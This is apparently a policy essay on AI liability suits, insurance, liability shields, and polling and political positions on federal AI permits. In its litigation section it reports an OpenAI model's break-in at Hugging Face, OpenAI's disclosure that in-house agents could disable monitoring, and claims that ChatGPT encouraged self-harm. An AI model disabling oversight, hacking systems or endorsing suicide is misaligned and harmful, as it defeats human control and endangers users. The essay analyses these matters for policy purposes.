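On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). This allegation resembles the usual argument in a design-defect case because it cites a safeguard the company already had.

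OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). A jury would have to consider what else was happening in his life, and might divide the blame.

In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine's case with others against OpenAI, twelve in all according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or explained methods of self-harm. Almost a year after the Raines sued, the court was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Four more people sued in October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the group.

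Grouping the cases should save money and may give families the resources to fight a rich company, but the process may take years. Federal courts grouped similar cases against social media companies in October 2022, and juries in New Mexico and California reached their first verdicts against such companies in state cases in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026).

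### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its model's break-in at Hugging Face in July. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's two main claims are that OpenAI created a "public nuisance" by endangering the public with advanced models developed without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

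California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and describes it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

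This suit comes closer to doing what a permit would do than Garcia's or the Raines' does, because it seeks to change how OpenAI develops its models before a catastrophe happens. The state also doesn't have to wait for a victim who can afford a lawyer. If the state wins, a judge could impose safety rules on OpenAI without a new statute, but those rules wouldn't bind other frontier developers.

Public nuisance is an uncertain basis for such an order. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. More recently, another California appeals court refused to revive nuisance and negligence claims by four school districts against social media companies (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). A state attorney general has more authority to bring a nuisance case than a school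 district. But California must show that OpenAI's conduct continues to threaten the public, as the lead paint still in people's houses did.

Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude from this that they should investigate their models less thoroughly, or publish less of what they find, unless a law such as SB 53 makes them report it.

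Other states have sued OpenAI over its promises, starting with Florida in June and followed by eight more on 14 October, including Arizona and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Deception claims avoid some of the hard questions about duty and defects, but they give companies another reason to promise less.

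Attorneys general are usually elected politicians who can choose which company to sue, so lawsuits carry some of the same danger of favouritism as permits. But OpenAI has better protection in court than it would under a permit, because it can keep releasing models until California persuades a judge to stop it.

| Suit | What a court has decided | Status | What remains an allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
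| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The app can count as a product in claims about its design | Settlement announced in January 2026 | That the chatbot was defective and caused the death |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Procedural matters only | Pending with other ChatGPT cases | That ChatGPT was defective and caused the death |
| California v. OpenAI | Nothing | Filed in November 2026 | That OpenAI endangered and misled the public |

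### Is existing law enough?

Lyons argues that litigation will discipline AI developers better than government approval would. He thinks each case helps show which abilities and designs injure people, and that practitioners can turn those lessons into industry standards. He admits litigation is slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it adapts better to a changing technology.

The social media verdicts offer some support for relying on lawsuits, since juries reached them without Congress creating a permit for apps. But the public learns less when a case settles, as Garcia's did. A court also has to see many injuries before it can find a pattern, which is tolerable for bad advice but terrible for engineered viruses. Lyons points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model without any government order. That shows what a cautious company may do, but a permit is meant for companies that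 would have released the model.

Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* accuses the industry of taking inconsistent positions on existing law. When legislators propose AI laws, companies and their allies say that general laws on negligence, defective products and consumer protection already cover the risks. But when sued under those laws, the companies argue that a chatbot is a service, so product liability does not apply, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy.

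The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. A company can believe both that tort law should apply to AI and that it has a good defence in a particular case. Sometimes the developer should pay nothing under existing law, because the user or a criminal was to blame. The companies that lobby are also not always the ones being sued.

Still, the industry's arguments in court would remove much of the legal protection its lobbyists say already exists. If chatbots are services rather than products, and developers owe users no duty of care, an injured person loses both main claims, product liability and negligence. The *Garcia* judge rejected these arguments at an early stage, so existing law may turn out to be adequate for ordinary injuries. But it is too early to call it adequate, because no appeals court has settled whether a chatbot is a product.

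### Ways to strengthen liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI systems count as products by defining them as products. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. It would also bar contract terms that unreasonably waive developers' liability, and let states keep stronger protections.

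This would help the Raines, or a patient hurt in an attack on a hospital. It would make little difference to the judgment-proof company in the invented example, because a clearer right to sue would not increase the amount the company could lose.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, tried to solve that problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, cases in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face break-in might be such a case if someone proved that only luck had kept the damage small.

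In the invented example, suppose the $500 million precaution also cuts the chance of a smaller, $100 million attack from 20% to 2%. With ordinary damages, the company with $10 billion would save another $18 million by buying the precaution. Its total saving would be $108 million, still far less than the precaution costs. But if a court awarded about $2.3 billion for the smaller attack, the total saving would reach $500 million, enough to cover the cost. The threat of such an award would be credible because the company could afford to pay it.

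The punitive part of that award would be about 22 times the victim's losses. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. It had allowed a ratio of 526 to 1 in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a company for harming people outside the case. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit that Weil would relax. Congress could avoid some of these obstacles by setting civil penalties for near misses.

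Setting the size of the award is a harder problem, because a jury would have to hear rival experts and estimate how likely a catastrophe had been. A bad guess could ruin a careful company. An agency deciding on a permit would need much the same knowledge, but under Weil's proposal the jury would at least have a real incident to examine, whereas the agency would have only test results.

### Compulsory insurance

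Legislators could also require developers to buy liability insurance, which Weil supports. An insurer covering the full $100 billion in the invented example would charge at least $1 billion without the precaution and only about $100 million with it. Taking the precaution would then save the company about $900 million in premiums, even if it had little money of its own.

No insurer is likely to sell a $100 billion policy. Even the nuclear industry's pool provides only about $16 billion. If the company with $10 billion also had $16 billion of cover, the precaution would save it and its insurers $234 million, less than half its cost. Some insurers are moving to cover less. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance contracts, introduced wording in January 2026 that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies.

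Insurers also need to know which precautions reduce the risk. They learned this for cars and buildings from thousands of claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. They would probably copy government tests or hire the same auditors that developers use.

Compulsory insurance can work like a permit. If Heron's developer may not release the model without a policy, an insurer that refuses to sell one has a veto. People who mainly distrust officials may prefer a private veto, since the developer can ask another insurer. A start-up may find an insurer's veto worse than a government permit, because an insurer does not have to publish its standards or explain a refusal.

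### Shields for developers

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their AI makes when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works, what it does badly and what instructions it follows. The protection would not cover reckless conduct.

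An early version of California's SB 813, from the same year, would instead have let a developer defend itself in an injury suit by showing that a licensed private organisation had certified its model. The White House goes further for one group of cases, asking Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes.

There are reasonable arguments for such shields. A doctor knows the patient and can check Heron's advice, while Heron's developer knows neither the patient nor the doctor. A developer that had to pay for every bad use of a general-purpose model might refuse useful requests or withdraw from medicine. A company that feared lawsuits might also decide not to publish the weights of harmless models, since it could not fix the copies later.

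But a broad shield from liability would remove the incentive that was supposed to make a permit unnecessary. If Heron's developer knew the model was helping people break into hospitals and could have stopped this cheaply, a rule that developers aren't responsible for other people's crimes would reward it for doing nothing. The developer is often the only party that can fix such a fault for every user at once.

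In 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the market, Congress shielded them from many claims and created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Vaccines still needed federal approval. None of the AI shields described here would create a similar fund, and the RISE Act relies on disclosure rather than approval.

### Why permits and lawsuits can work together

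Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation sets a minimum standard for companies that could not pay damages or might escape a lawsuit, and liability gives companies a reason to do more when they know about a danger the regulator has missed. Lawsuits can also allow the required minimum to be lower, which leaves more room for harmless models.

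Suppose Congress required the $500 million precaution in the invented example as a condition of a permit. Suppose also that the agency has never considered hospital scheduling, but the developer knows its model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of losses there. For $5 million, the developer could halve that chance, saving $10 million in expected damages. A company with $10 billion can pay a $1 billion judgment, so if it expects victims to sue successfully, it will spend the $5 million without an order from the agency.

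Combining permits with lawsuits fails if the permit bars the lawsuits, and whether it does depends on how Congress writes the statute. The combination also costs more than either method alone, since the developer must satisfy the agency and still prepare for court. For a model whose worst likely fault is bad tax advice, the extra cost of a permit would probably be wasted.

A permit could make lawsuits work better. The agency could require developers to keep secure records that would help a victim find out whether an attacker used their models, at least for models run on the developers' own servers. It could also require developers to carry enough insurance to pay large claims. Neither requirement would make officials judge whether Heron was safe or give them a reason to examine its political opinions.

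## Who wants federal permits, and who opposes them?

Most Americans, including majorities of both parties, want someone to check powerful AI models before companies release them. Polls are less clear about who should do the checking and whether states should keep their own rules. Companies and politicians are more divided than voters, and some AI companies have changed position since 2023.

### Worry about AI and support for approval

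*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too quickly". These results do not show support for permits, because people who worry about their jobs or a nearby data centre might want something different. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

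At almost the same time, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 adults, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, but a company could meet independent standards without getting the government's permission.

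The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter rules, asked 1,007 likely voters directly about government review on 10 and 11 June. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 65% wanted developers of the most advanced models to "submit them for government safety review" before release, while 22% preferred voluntary testing. Republicans chose required review by 62% to 24%. Even this is not quite support for permits, because AIPI did not specify whether the government could refuse to allow a release. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, Heron's developer would have to submit the model but could release it even after a bad result.

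Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closer. The polling company paid for its own survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while Anthropic's Fable was off the market. Eighty percent would give the federal government "authority to block the release" of a system "found to pose a risk". That proposal is easy to support because it assumes someone has already established the danger.

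Adults were more cautious when Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety. In that poll, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company, and 35% were unsure.

### How wording changes the answer

Poll results can depend as much on the alternatives offered as on the proposal. In the AIPI poll, 63% preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation at all. When the alternative was required safety measures, 21% preferred the ban and 66% preferred the safety measures. An advocate could therefore quote either 63% or 21% as the share of voters who want a ban.

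In an AIPI poll, 68% chose a formal review process for AI over a lighter one in which the government mostly steps in after problems occur. The question also compared AI review to drug approval. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported the result as 68% who "would support" a formal review process. This simplification did little harm, since 65% supported a formal review in a separate question that gave arguments on both sides.

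Poll answers may also depend on who would run the programme. When AIPI described the federal government's existing work with AI companies, 59% of respondents overall and 56% of Democrats supported government testing. A bill in Congress that would make companies test their own models had more support, at 71% overall and 72% among Democrats. Some Democrats may not want to endorse a programme run by President Trump's officials, though the questions also differed in other ways.

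The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports a much larger margin. The institute, a conservative group that focuses on families, surveyed 1,000 people with the polling firm YouGov on 7 May 2026. Of these, 82% supported the White House's proposal to vet models and 4% opposed it. Support was 90% among Trump voters and 79% among Kamala Harris voters. The institute and AIPI both finished their surveys before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic on 12 June, so neither poll measured the order's effect on opinion.

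Some polls measure support for a different kind of permit. In *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 78% of 2,509 adults nationally wanted new AI programs that make critical decisions to pass a government test first. The survey's examples included hiring and loan applications. Colorado regulates such uses of AI, but a frontier model might never be used for any of them.

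### Washington or the states?

Wording affects answers most on questions about federal and state power. Two polls from November 2025, both sponsored by groups that had already taken a side, seem to contradict each other. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the network of technology executives commissioned from Morning Consult, found strong support for a single national policy. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* found strong opposition to blocking state rules.

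| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 voters | Support or oppose adding "a provision to a military spending bill that would block states" from regulating AI | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% unsure |
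| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | States may set their own rules, may regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation", or may not regulate | 20%, 50% and 16%, with 14% unsure |

TechNet's poll did not let people say they were unsure. Support for a national policy rose to 75% after TechNet asked a series of questions about China, start-ups and conflicting state laws. *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (TechNet, 2025) publicised the higher number. It also reported that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question had asked about "national security standards", which far fewer people would expect a state to set.

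The AIPI poll suggests how both results could be true. In it, 70% of respondents would let states regulate AI at least until Congress acts, and 66% chose an answer under which state regulation stops either now or once Congress legislates. Many voters may therefore want one national policy but object to removing state rules before it exists. They may not have realised, though, that "until Congress passes federal legislation" could mean cancelling state laws they like.

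Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the public most trusts independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. The group, which advises progressives, also found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, while 54% wanted the government to write rules. These preferences fit the FRONTIER Act's private auditors at least as well as a permit agency.

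### How company positions have moved

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that licensing could be right for models above some level of capability. Two years later, after President Trump had repealed President Biden's AI order, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, officials privately vetted its first customers. OpenAI argued that this kind of government access should not be the "long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE. That objection does not rule out a permit law, because a statute with published tests would work differently from private vetting.

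Anthropic has moved towards supporting stronger federal power. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to cut back the parts of SB 1047 that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that officials should be able to stop or discourage the release of a frontier model if a third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei also called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

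The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic days later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Hegseth did not issue the order, but his reaction shows why a developer might want those protections written into law.

By the end of September, Amodei had promised to slow work on the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of frontier AI companies wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Those leaders also have a commercial reason to want a rule that slows their rivals as well as their own companies.

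Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models in 2023, and in June 2026 its president, Brad Smith, welcomed Trump's voluntary review. Google told the Commerce Department in 2023 that it would rather have existing agencies share the work of regulating AI than create a "Department of AI". Meta had more to lose from a permit at that time, because it published the weights of its main models. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, argued that regulating AI research would protect the leading companies from competition. The investor Marc Andreessen warned of a government-protected cartel. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backs many start-ups that might have to pay for permits or that build on open models.

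The disputes of June 2026 made formal rules more attractive to parts of the industry. In PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association sees a "real need for a formal process" and wants to avoid one-off licences. Industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, so a company's public praise is weak evidence that it likes the present system.

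### Campaign money

The industry also spends heavily on elections, largely through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The best-known, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, over six times CAISI's annual budget. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a light national standard in place of separate state laws. Meta set up its own super PACs to influence state races.

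The main opposing network, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its leaders are two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson, who is also president of ARI, and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy arm in February 2026. The industry has therefore funded both sides, though it has given more to opponents of strict regulation. By May the rival camps were spending millions of dollars on congressional candidates, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026).

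The November election did not clearly show whether voters want permits. Democrats won the House, but both networks supported candidates from both parties, and Navigator Research found that AI was still a lower priority for voters than inflation and the economy. The networks' spending may matter more to legislators than the election result, since a politician who expects an expensive campaign against them has a reason to drop a bill. Even so, Claims Journal reported before the election that many candidates in both parties were running against the expansion of AI.

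### Why neither party is united

Republicans who worry mainly about national security disagree with those who worry mainly about regulation. Kevin Hassett, who leads the White House's National Economic Council, said in spring 2026 that companies should release models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, his standard would require a permit. David Sacks, by contrast, defended the June order by arguing that a 30-day review would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

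Free-market groups have focused on state AI laws. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". States' rights conservatives such as Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders and Ron DeSantis have resisted federal attempts to override state AI laws, but they need not oppose federal testing. The Institute for Family Studies, for example, campaigns against preemption but supports White House vetting. A federal permit that left states free to add their own rules would satisfy both aims.

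Safety-minded Democrats, such as Senator Mark Warner and Representative Lori Trahan, want federal duties that companies cannot abandon. This is difficult for their party because Trump's officials would be the first to use any new power, and only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of Trump's handling of AI. Other Democrats worry about driving companies away, as Colorado's debate showed.

Civil liberties groups disagree too. EPIC wants strong rules on privacy and discrimination and defends the states' power to write them. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) accepts that lawmakers must deal with genuine harms but warns against laws "that prevent Americans from criticizing those in power".

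The table pairs each group's main aim with a compromise it might accept, judging from the positions its members have taken.

| Group | Main aim | Possible compromise | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security Republicans | Finding hacking and weapons risks early | A quick federal power to block a few dangerous models | Delays that help China |
| Pro-market Republicans | One light national rule | Disclosure and voluntary tests, with temporary preemption | Approval for every release |
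| States' rights conservatives | State power to protect children and artists | A federal permit or block that leaves state laws in force | A federal ceiling |
| Safety-minded Democrats | Binding duties and outside checks | Narrow preemption in exchange for strong federal duties | Losing state laws before federal rules are ready |
| Free-speech groups | Keeping officials away from content | Tests for named dangers, with prompt court review | Conditions on a model's political answers |

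National-security Republicans and safety-minded Democrats could both support a federal power to block models that fail a published test for a few extreme dangers, and good court review might reassure free-speech groups. On preemption, states' rights conservatives join most safety-minded Democrats in defending state laws, while pro-market Republicans and much of the industry want to override them. A sponsor who adds broad preemption to win over the industry therefore risks losing supporters of the blocking power, but without preemption, pro-market Republicans have little reason to vote for the bill.
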